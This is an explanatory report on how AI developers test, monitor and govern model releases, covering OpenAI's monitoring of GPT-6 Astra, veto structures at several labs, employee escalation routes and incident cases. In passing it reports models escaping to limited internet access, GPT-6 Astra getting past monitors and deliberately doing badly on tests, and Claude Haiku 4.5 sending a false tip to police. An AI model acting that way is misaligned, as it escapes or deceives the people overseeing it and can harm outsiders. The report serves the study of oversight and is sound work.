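OpenAI said that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, though the figure varies between kinds of work. The percentage applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, so eWeek overstated it by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster devoted to policing models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring directly.

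The pauses also delayed research. In mid-August a significant number of research jobs were still waiting for secure environments, and some small experiments remained on hold in September. OpenAI decided never to restart the training run involved in the September incident, although the model's training had already penalised that kind of escape. It planned a new run with additional measures to keep the model on task. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running during the September pause, so the pause slowed work on future products while current ones continued to earn money.

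OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors might interrupt users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Someone using ChatGPT could review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through another company's software would stop. Security staff protecting their own systems were among the users most likely to face these interruptions.

In return, OpenAI found out about trouble much sooner. It took a week to learn of the July incident, but its reviewers received an alert about the September one within about 18 minutes. The September incident was different and less serious, so the new monitoring may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, to cover training as well as release.

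### What testing time buys

A model that shows no failures in 10,000 test conversations may still fail, but too rarely to show up in a sample of that size. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the highest rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. That rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

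For 10,000 clean conversations, 3/n is 0.03%. At that rate a product with 100 million conversations would have 30,000 failures.

| Test conversations without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

These are upper limits, and the real number of failures may be zero. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests. To show in this way that a failure happens no more than once in 100 million conversations, the team would need 300 million clean tests, more than the number of conversations the product would have.

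Running ten times as many tests need not take ten times as long, because a company with enough computers can run many conversations at once. Other work is harder to speed up. Staff have to read the suspicious results, work out what caused them, change the model and test it again. Clean results from before the change apply to the old version, so a late fix can mean repeating much of the testing. A task that takes an agent two days also takes two days to test, no matter how many copies run at once.

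The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. A team learns much less from ten thousand versions of the same question than from ten thousand different ones. Real users will try things that no tester thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Repeating the same tests does not reduce any of these problems.

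Teams can learn faster by testing situations in which a failure is likely. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 56% of OpenAI's tests of this kind, so five of them would have had about a 98% chance of producing at least one failure. By contrast, 10,000 random tests would have about a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary conversations. Designing these situations takes people who understand how models fail, and a short deadline limits what they can try. The results are also harder to convert into a failure rate for ordinary use, because customers rarely create such situations.

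### When companies shortened testing

OpenAI's delays in 2026 followed years of criticism that it tested too quickly. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI's own description of GPT-4o's testing, in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, sounds much less rushed. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to the model for several months before launch. Both accounts can be true, because the outside testers worked with versions from different stages of training, while a final check has to wait for something close to the finished model. A company can therefore report months of testing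 and still leave its staff a week for the tests that decide the release.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from several months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Judging by the arithmetic above, automation shortens the repetitive part of testing. It saves much less time for an outside expert who has to learn how a new model behaves before thinking of ways to break it.

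NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta would soon use software for up to 90% of its assessments of the risks that product changes pose to privacy and society. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human experts for new or complex ones. If it sorts the cases correctly, its experts will have more time for the changes that matter, but no expert would see a serious risk that was mistaken for a routine one.

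### Error budgets

Teams that run websites and other online services also have to choose between releasing sooner and avoiding failures. Google's engineers popularised one way to do this in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A team first agrees what share of the time the service must work. A target of 99.9% over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, allows 43.2 minutes of failure, which is the team's error budget. Developers may release updates while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, they release only urgent repairs until the service is back within its target.

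With this method, both sides agree on a number in advance instead of arguing about each launch. It also gives product teams a reason to care about testing, because a careless update uses up time they could have spent on the next one.

AI developers could use error budgets for failures that are frequent and limited in their effects. OpenAI, for example, could cap the share of legitimate tasks that Astra's monitors interrupt, measure that share every week and hold back changes to the monitors when it exceeds the cap. There would be plenty of cases to count, and most users could recover from an interrupted task.

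The method does not suit rare, severe failures. If a model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster, there is about a 90% chance that no such disaster will happen in ten years. The budget would look untouched throughout, and the rule would keep allowing releases. A disaster would then exceed any budget a company could reasonably have set, and stopping the next release would not help the people already harmed.

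A company can instead count near misses, which are more common than disasters. OpenAI in effect set its limit at zero in September 2026, when it stopped training its most capable models until 1 October because one model had limited internet access. Such a strict limit lets a company act before anyone gets hurt, but only if its monitors notice the near miss, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes got past the monitors in OpenAI's own tests.

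## Who inside a company can stop a release

A safety review delays a release only if someone who can stop the release acts on the result. Developers give that power to different people, and their published rules often leave its limits unclear. How effective the role is depends on what starts a review, who can overrule the reviewer, who appoints and pays them, and whether the public learns what they decided. It also depends on what happens when the reviewer stays silent. A launch that needs the reviewer's signature has to wait if they are ill or undecided, but it goes ahead if they only have a right to object.

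### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee of senior staff from across the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, it examines every frontier model planned for release, internal agents that greatly extend what AI can do, and major changes to existing products. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. It reads a report on the model's capabilities and, for dangerous models, another on the safeguards. It can then recommend the release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions.

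The group cannot hold up a launch by failing to reach a view. The framework gives it no ability to "filibuster", so leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive names) can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and decides whom to reappoint, so a member who objects to a launch is objecting to the person who controls their place in the group.

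OpenAI records the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. For major releases, the company also publishes test results and its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to publish the recommendation itself, so the public might never learn that leadership had rejected it. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the group.

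The Safety and Security Committee, made up of OpenAI directors, ranks above leadership. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But a launch does not need the committee's vote, so these powers affect it only when a director chooses to use them.

The committee has become stronger since the framework was written in April 2025. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for letting OpenAI reorganise its business. Under the terms they announced, the committee can require safeguards and halt a release even when a model meets the company's own thresholds. If it does not intervene, leadership's decision stands. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may not sit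 on the board of the business.

OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It bars a release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it gives the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversight of risks in Europe. It leaves the question of who decides to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

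OpenAI has announced a rewrite of the framework, eWeek reported. In April 2025 the company expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but it announced the rewrite only after its warning about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and moved the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. The advisory group relies on other staff for its evidence, so the reorganization could weaken its reviews without changing its formal powers.

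### Anthropic

Anthropic gives the main role to one named officer, who is a paid employee of the company. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on developing and releasing models. The officer and the chief executive also make the final judgement on each of the company's risk reports. An officer who withheld approval would therefore delay a report, whereas OpenAI's advisory group cannot delay one by staying silent. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who appoints the officer.

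Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive a risk report after the officer and the chief executive have approved it. If they say nothing, the decision stands. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report, so either could block it by staying silent. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as extra oversight for special cases. The policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison with rivals plays a "major role", and that choice affects how often such cases arise.

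The Trust has five trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewer. Its greatest power is to elect and remove directors, who could replace the chief executive.

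In October 2026, the Trust had less influence over the board than its formal share of the seats suggested. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on LessWrong (loops, 2026), the Trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The Trust's directors could not outvote the others until the Trust filled the vacancy.

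Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public adds another check on the Trust. The company's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single share, while the Trust would elect most of the board, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

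*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how, from the start, a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time. Outsiders cannot check the current terms because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement.

| Role | What starts its review | If it stays silent | Who can overrule it | Who appoints it | What the public learns |
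|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | A planned release or major change | Leadership can go ahead | Leadership | Leadership | Test results for major releases, though not necessarily its advice |
| OpenAI's leadership | Advice from the group | No launch | The board and its safety committee | The board | Its reasons for major releases |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its own decision to look | Leadership's decision stands | Nobody the framework names | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Nothing the framework guarantees |
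| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | A risk report or a decision on a model | The report waits | Not stated | Not stated | The risk report, with some parts removed |
| Anthropic's board | A report already approved | The decision stands, except in special cases | The Trust and shareholders, by replacing directors | The Trust and shareholders | Nothing the policy guarantees |
| Anthropic's Trust | A report already approved | The decision stands, except in special cases | A large majority of shareholders, by changing the Trust | Existing trustees | Outside reviews, if they are public |

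### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's capability levels determine when it reviews a model, but outsiders do not know who can decide that a model has failed. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company set out clearly who has authority to make decisions and appoint an executive risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found only a mention of "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework. The framework does not name a decision-maker, so readers cannot tell from it whose silence would affect a release or who could overrule whom.

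Microsoft's framework is clearer about who is responsible. It delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives, who depend on the company for their jobs and salaries. The company also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, although Stelling and colleagues found that the framework does not clearly define the officer's duties. Independent internal auditors can examine how Microsoft applies the framework, but it is unclear whether they would assess the risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure. If they only checked procedure, they could approve a dangerous release that had followed it.

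### A rating of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, compared the frameworks of 12 developers in a rating dated December 2025. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and a firm commitment earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Four areas had equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

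Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% in governance, where the median was 20%. Developers could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

| What the raters looked for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google DeepMind |
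|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | 50% | 25% or less | 75% | 25% or less |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% | 75% | 75% | At least 50% |
| An executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 25% | 12% |

Rules for deciding whether to proceed were the strongest part of decision-making. Ten of the 12 frameworks scored at least 50% on these rules, but nine scored 25% or less on risk ownership. Many companies had therefore described how they would decide without making anyone clearly answerable for the risk.

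The rating measures what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised in its framework. A company with careful staff but a thin document would score too low. The scores also don't measure how well a process works. OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee, although its leadership can ignore the committee's advice, and 75% for decision rules that clearly give the chief executive the final say.

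Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's, for example, is based on its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. The raters were not entirely independent either, because SaferAI had helped G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, write its framework, which came third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its place.

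### The arithmetic of several vetoes

Giving more people a veto makes it less likely that an unsafe model gets through and more likely that someone blocks a safe one. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones, and any one of them can stop a release. If they judge independently, all three will miss an unsafe model 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). All three will approve a safe model about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so they will wrongly block about 14% of safe models.

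Now suppose a company considers 1,000 models over many years, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Reviewers with a veto | Unsafe models released, out of 100 | Safe models blocked, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 9 | 88 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 128 |

A second reviewer stops 21 more unsafe models but blocks about 43 more safe ones, about two for each unsafe one. A third stops only about six more unsafe models and blocks another 41 safe ones. Each added reviewer blocks almost as many safe models as the last but stops fewer unsafe ones, because fewer are left to find.

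These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, but in practice they may all read the same test results. Suppose the tests cannot reveal the danger in 20% of unsafe models, so every reviewer misses it. If each reviewer still misses 30% of unsafe models overall, each must miss 12.5% of the remaining 80%. If those remaining mistakes are independent, all three reviewers miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20% of unsafe models. In general, if the tests cannot reveal the danger in a share c of unsafe models and each reviewer misses a share q of the rest, n reviewers all miss a share c + (1 − c)qⁿ. Adding reviewers cannot reduce this share below c.

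| Dangers the shared tests cannot reveal | Unsafe models that all three reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% |

Three reviewers may block just as many safe models even when the protection they add shrinks. If they block safe models because they differ in how cautious they are, the three still wrongly block 14% of safe models while providing little more protection than one reviewer would.

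At OpenAI, the advisory group and leadership work from the same reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the safety committee depends on what they pass on to it. At Anthropic, the officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust receive the same risk report. If a model deliberately did badly on a test, as GPT-6 Astra could, the result would mislead everyone who read it. A reviewer who runs different tests or asks different people therefore adds more protection than another reader of the same report. OpenAI's advisory group may seek an independent expert's opinion for this reason, but the framework does not require it to.

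### What happened when people used their power

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

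The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, and they never explained their reasons well enough to win the staff over. The law firm WilmerHale, which examined the events for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to stop the release beforehand.

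Directors whose only power is to dismiss the chief executive are unlikely to use it over a single model. The power that OpenAI's safety committee gained in 2025 is easier to use, because the committee can hold back one release without dismissing anyone. Holding back a valuable product might still anger staff and investors, but the committee could point to commitments the company had made to two state governments. Anthropic's Trust can block a risk report only in special cases and otherwise has to work through the directors it elects.

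The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had refused to release a chatbot built by two of the company's researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had pressed for its release. At least once, the executives said it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The researchers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public the next year. Google's refusal had kept its own product off the market but did not stop the researchers from building another elsewhere. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both men.

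OpenAI also stopped a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain's explanation covered the model's faults but not who made the decision. If the product managers, the safety staff and the chief executive all agreed that the model was not ready, nobody needed a veto. A case would show that a veto works against opposition only if someone senior wanted to launch and was overruled. The Google case comes closer, since the researchers wanted a release, but the executives who refused outranked them. Public accounts of AI companies contain few, if any, clear cases of a safety reviewer stopping a launch that the chief executive wanted.

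### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA has a longer record of formal disagreement about whether to go ahead. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its wing during the launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme controlled its own safety requirements and exemptions from them, and was also responsible for cost and schedule. It recommended giving control of both the requirements and the exemptions to an independent technical authority. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and its staff would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

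NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. A programme manager who wants an exemption from one of their requirements needs their explicit agreement. If the two sides disagree, they can take the dispute as far as the agency's administrator. The people who hold this authority are independent of the programme they check, but they still work for NASA.

Two later shuttle launches show how the arrangement works under pressure. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for Discovery because foam might still come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained publicly that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, although one safe flight cannot show that he judged the risk correctly. In February 2009, after a valve had broken on an earlier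 shuttle flight, a flight review declined to clear Discovery for launch until engineers understood the danger better, and it flew in March.

Decisions need the approval of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as they do with a NASA technical authority, but the officer shares the final judgement with the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue. OpenAI's advisory group is less like NASA's arrangement, since leadership can proceed without its approval. An AI company could adopt the separate budget and the public record of overrides without giving anyone an absolute veto. Unlike NASA, however, it is not a government agency and has rivals that may release a similar product first.

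### Whether vetoes slow useful work too much

Opponents of vetoes worry that delay deprives people of a product they would have used, and that reviewers may be too cautious in order to protect themselves. If a reviewer passes a model that causes a disaster, people will know who approved it, but few will notice the good that a blocked model would have done. The more people have a veto, the more likely it is that at least one of them thinks this way.

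The strength of this objection depends on how much harm an unsafe release would do. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost a company $40 million. If each wrongly blocked model is delayed that long, a third independent reviewer is worth having once the average unsafe release would do about $260 million of damage. That would justify a third reviewer for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, but not for a chatbot that sometimes gives poor restaurant advice. If the reviewers share tests that miss 20% of the dangers, the break-even figure rises to about $1.5 billion, because the third reviewer catches so little that the others missed. A company in that position should spend the money on better tests first.

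Supporters of vetoes reply that advice alone lets an organisation treat a concern as settled once it has written the concern down. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, make this argument about the military use of AI research. In their model, n people share responsibility equally and each link between them holds with probability α, so the enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n, or about 13% with six people and α at 0.95. The model assumes that a veto raises this share to 100%, so the calculation illustrates their argument but doesn't test it.

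Their practical proposals address more of the objection. They would limit a veto to triggers defined in advance, have a group decide, allow appeals and protect objectors from retaliation. A reviewer then could not block a model over a vague worry, and a mistaken block could be lifted quickly. In its framework, OpenAI already asks its advisory group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and provides a fast track for urgent risks.

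A company could also make each block expire after two weeks unless the reviewer names a failed test or a missing piece of evidence. This would limit how long an indecisive reviewer could delay a release. But a product team could then get a block lifted by withholding evidence until the deadline passed, so the two weeks should start only once the reviewer has everything they asked for.

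## How a worried employee's warning reaches the people who decide

The first person to notice a danger is often a junior researcher reading test results or an engineer looking through logs. Executives and directors can't act on it until they hear about it, and the warning first has to get past colleagues with deadlines, a manager with other worries and sometimes an executive who would rather not hear it.

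### From noticing to appeal

A warning goes through seven steps, and a company can write a rule for each.

| Step | How it commonly fails | What a working rule specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Monitors miss the event, or nobody reads the alert | Which events raise an alert and who reads it |
| Recording | The concern stays in a conversation | A dated entry with the evidence attached |
| Judging severity | The team that wants to launch grades the problem | Written thresholds and a grader from another team |
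| Passing it up | A manager softens the concern or sits on it | A named recipient, a deputy and a deadline |
| Deciding | Leaders put the decision off until after the launch | A deadline, and what happens to the launch if it passes |
| Replying | The employee hears nothing | A date for an answer with reasons |
| Appeal | The appeal goes to the person who said no | A different decider, named in advance |

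The most important part of these rules covers what happens when nobody answers a warning. For example, a company could give its head of safety four hours to respond to a serious report, then send it to a deputy, and hold the launch if the deputy doesn't respond either. Without such a rule, the company launches on schedule even if a busy executive never read the report.

A route made up of several fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. If the first four steps each work 80% of the time, independently, a danger reaches a decider in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of cases. If the company adds a second, separate route for the steps after noticing, the figure rises to 0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.8³)²), or about 61%. The second route can't help with the 20% of dangers that nobody notices, and it adds little if it leads to the same manager.

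A warning from two OpenAI employees reached top executives but, according to the employees, led to no new security measures. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by Business Standard, describes emails the two sent months before the company's models reached Hugging Face's systems. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

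The first four steps worked here, and the employees even got a reply. But they had no one else to appeal to, and the executives who considered the warning were also trying to meet the release date. In 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same story, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every report seriously and has dedicated channels for safety concerns.

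Other staff had warned leaders and the board about related problems since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter. Staff complained, for example, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI said that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

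In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The incident probably did more to prompt the move than the years of warnings. These stories also favour warnings that came true, because reporters had little reason to look for employees whose fears came to nothing, so we can't tell from them how often OpenAI's executives were wrong to carry on.

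### The routes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed concerns about launches or research plans to the teams responsible for those subjects. An employee's concern about a launch could therefore go to the people preparing it. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, created a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith worry that a product or model could harm customers, other people or society, including worries about gaps in testing or weak monitoring.

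OpenAI encourages worried employees to talk to colleagues first. At any time, they can also go to the Compliance team or report anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts on the subject and can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The policy has firmer deadlines for misconduct reports than for safety concerns. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to notify the employee once the review is over. The deadlines therefore apply if an engineer reports that a colleague deliberately skipped a required test, which is misconduct, but not if everyone ran the required tests and she thinks the tests missed something, although that may be the more dangerous case.

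Compliance also limits its review to whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can close the matter as a business or policy decision. It does not rule on whether the model is safe, which is the question the employee is likely to ask. This limit is sensible for a team that may know little about cyberattacks or biology. The policy has no appeal for safety concerns, and a review does not delay the launch. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, found the new category an improvement but thought it unclear whether the experts Compliance consults would come from inside or outside the company.

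On 16 September 2026, OpenAI opened another route, for incidents in which a model does something its developers did not intend. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case for possible public disclosure. Safety and alignment staff then put it on one of three tracks. Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually involving other organisations, take longer. Security or legal duties can delay the release of details.

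An employee who wanted to disclose a case but lost the argument could go to senior leadership. By November, according to EconoTimes, such disagreements went to the Safety Advisory Group instead. The employee can now appeal to a committee, although leadership appoints its members.

These deadlines don't apply to incidents that nobody has noticed. OpenAI published six cases with the new rules, and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that case, whereas the deadline for publishing one like it is only six or 12 business days. If the deadline runs from the day a reviewer assigns a track, rather than the day an employee flags the case, a backlog of unassigned cases can also grow without anyone missing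 a deadline.

Anthropic built its reporting channel into its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the May 2025 version, which the company has since rewritten, staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic promised to protect people who reported a breach, and the officer had to tell the board about substantial cases.

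This route is shorter than OpenAI's because the report goes straight to someone who approves releases. It is also narrower, because a researcher who finds a danger that the policy does not mention has no breach to report, whereas at OpenAI she could still raise it as a safety concern. The exception for the officer's own conduct is important because the officer may have approved the decision the researcher is complaining about.

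### Stopping first and arguing later

All these routes leave the work running while people discuss it. Many construction and manufacturing employers instead use stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous without fear of punishment. The best-known version is the cord above Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who sees a defect pulls it to call a team leader. If they cannot fix the problem before the car reaches a set point, that part of the line stops. Nobody has to approve the stop, so an absent or hesitant manager can't prevent it.

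Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applied this idea to AI. Her proposal is for an imagined US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff who suspects extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people:

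1. The employee tells a designated contact, who carries out the halt. The contact has no dealings with the model while on duty, so that it cannot talk them out of it.
2. Within an hour, the employee justifies the halt to the project's compliance and risk monitoring teams.
3. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause. Before training resumes, the technical team has to present a safety case.

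An employee who can order a pause could do so as sabotage or out of excessive caution. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but notes that a model might escape control before anyone reviewed the request. Requiring senior approval for pauses longer than about an hour limits the damage a saboteur could do.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that staff halt a run 200 times a year, each halt lasts an hour and costs $100,000, and only one is justified. The 199 false alarms cost about $20 million, which is cheap if the justified halt prevents a serious theft or attack. If every halt lasted a week, the false alarms would cost more than $3 billion. A company can therefore afford to let junior staff order short halts even if most are wrong, but not long ones.

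OpenAI's automatic pause does part of this job when a research model reaches the internet. A person could also pull a cord over something the monitors were not built to detect, such as a suspicious pattern across several tests. The full proposal would still be harder for a private company to adopt than for a single national project, because the company's rivals would keep training during the halt.

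Existing labour law gives AI staff little power to stop work they consider unsafe. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld workers' right to refuse a task if they reasonably feared death or serious injury, but that right doesn't let them shut down the whole site. AI researchers are also rarely in danger themselves, since the harm they worry about would mostly fall on strangers.

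A halt also needs a fair way to settle the resulting dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews a dissenting expert's case. Ideally, the panel members know the subject and sit outside the dissenter's chain of command. A surrogate can argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous, and the dissenter can appeal. She contrasts this with channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement and give them little obligation to respond. OpenAI's policy lies between the two, because Compliance must review the concern but does not have to resolve it.

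### Tumbler Ridge: a warning about a user

In February 2026 a shooter carried out one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged conversations about gun violence. Some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because the company saw no credible and imminent plan to harm anyone.

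OpenAI therefore noticed the danger, and its staff argued about it at length, but who made the final decision is disputed. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police. That team is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, and its work includes protecting the company's reputation. OpenAI denies the allegation. If OpenAI is right, staff applied a threshold that turned out to be too high.

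A better rule would have helped in either case. It would have assigned the decision to someone with no responsibility for public relations, required a written reason, and set a date to review the account again. Reviewers would then have had another chance to act during the eight months before the shooting.

After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for contacting police and would have reported the account under the new ones. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised. The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that the company is contesting an order from the province's privacy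 commissioner to hand over documents, which could show who decided what.

A lower threshold would also send the police to more people who pose no danger. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. Reviewers might report 20 accounts to the police under a strict rule and catch one of the five, or report 500 under a looser rule and catch four. The looser rule would give the police three more chances to prevent an attack, but would also send them to 496 people who were never going to hurt anyone, some of them writing fiction or in a mental health crisis. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the company has the real ones. The staff who argued in June 2025 could not have known which of the flagged users was dangerous, even though the case for the looser rule looks obvious after a shooting.

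### Philadelphia: a warning that came late

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October, after Anthropic published an investigation of unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

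A dozen people at OpenAI had discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, whereas no employee at Anthropic could escalate the false tip until someone found it. Marking the tip as spam also ruled out a police complaint, the other likely source of a warning. Outsiders may not know that an AI model was involved, so a company can't count on them to report its models' mistakes.

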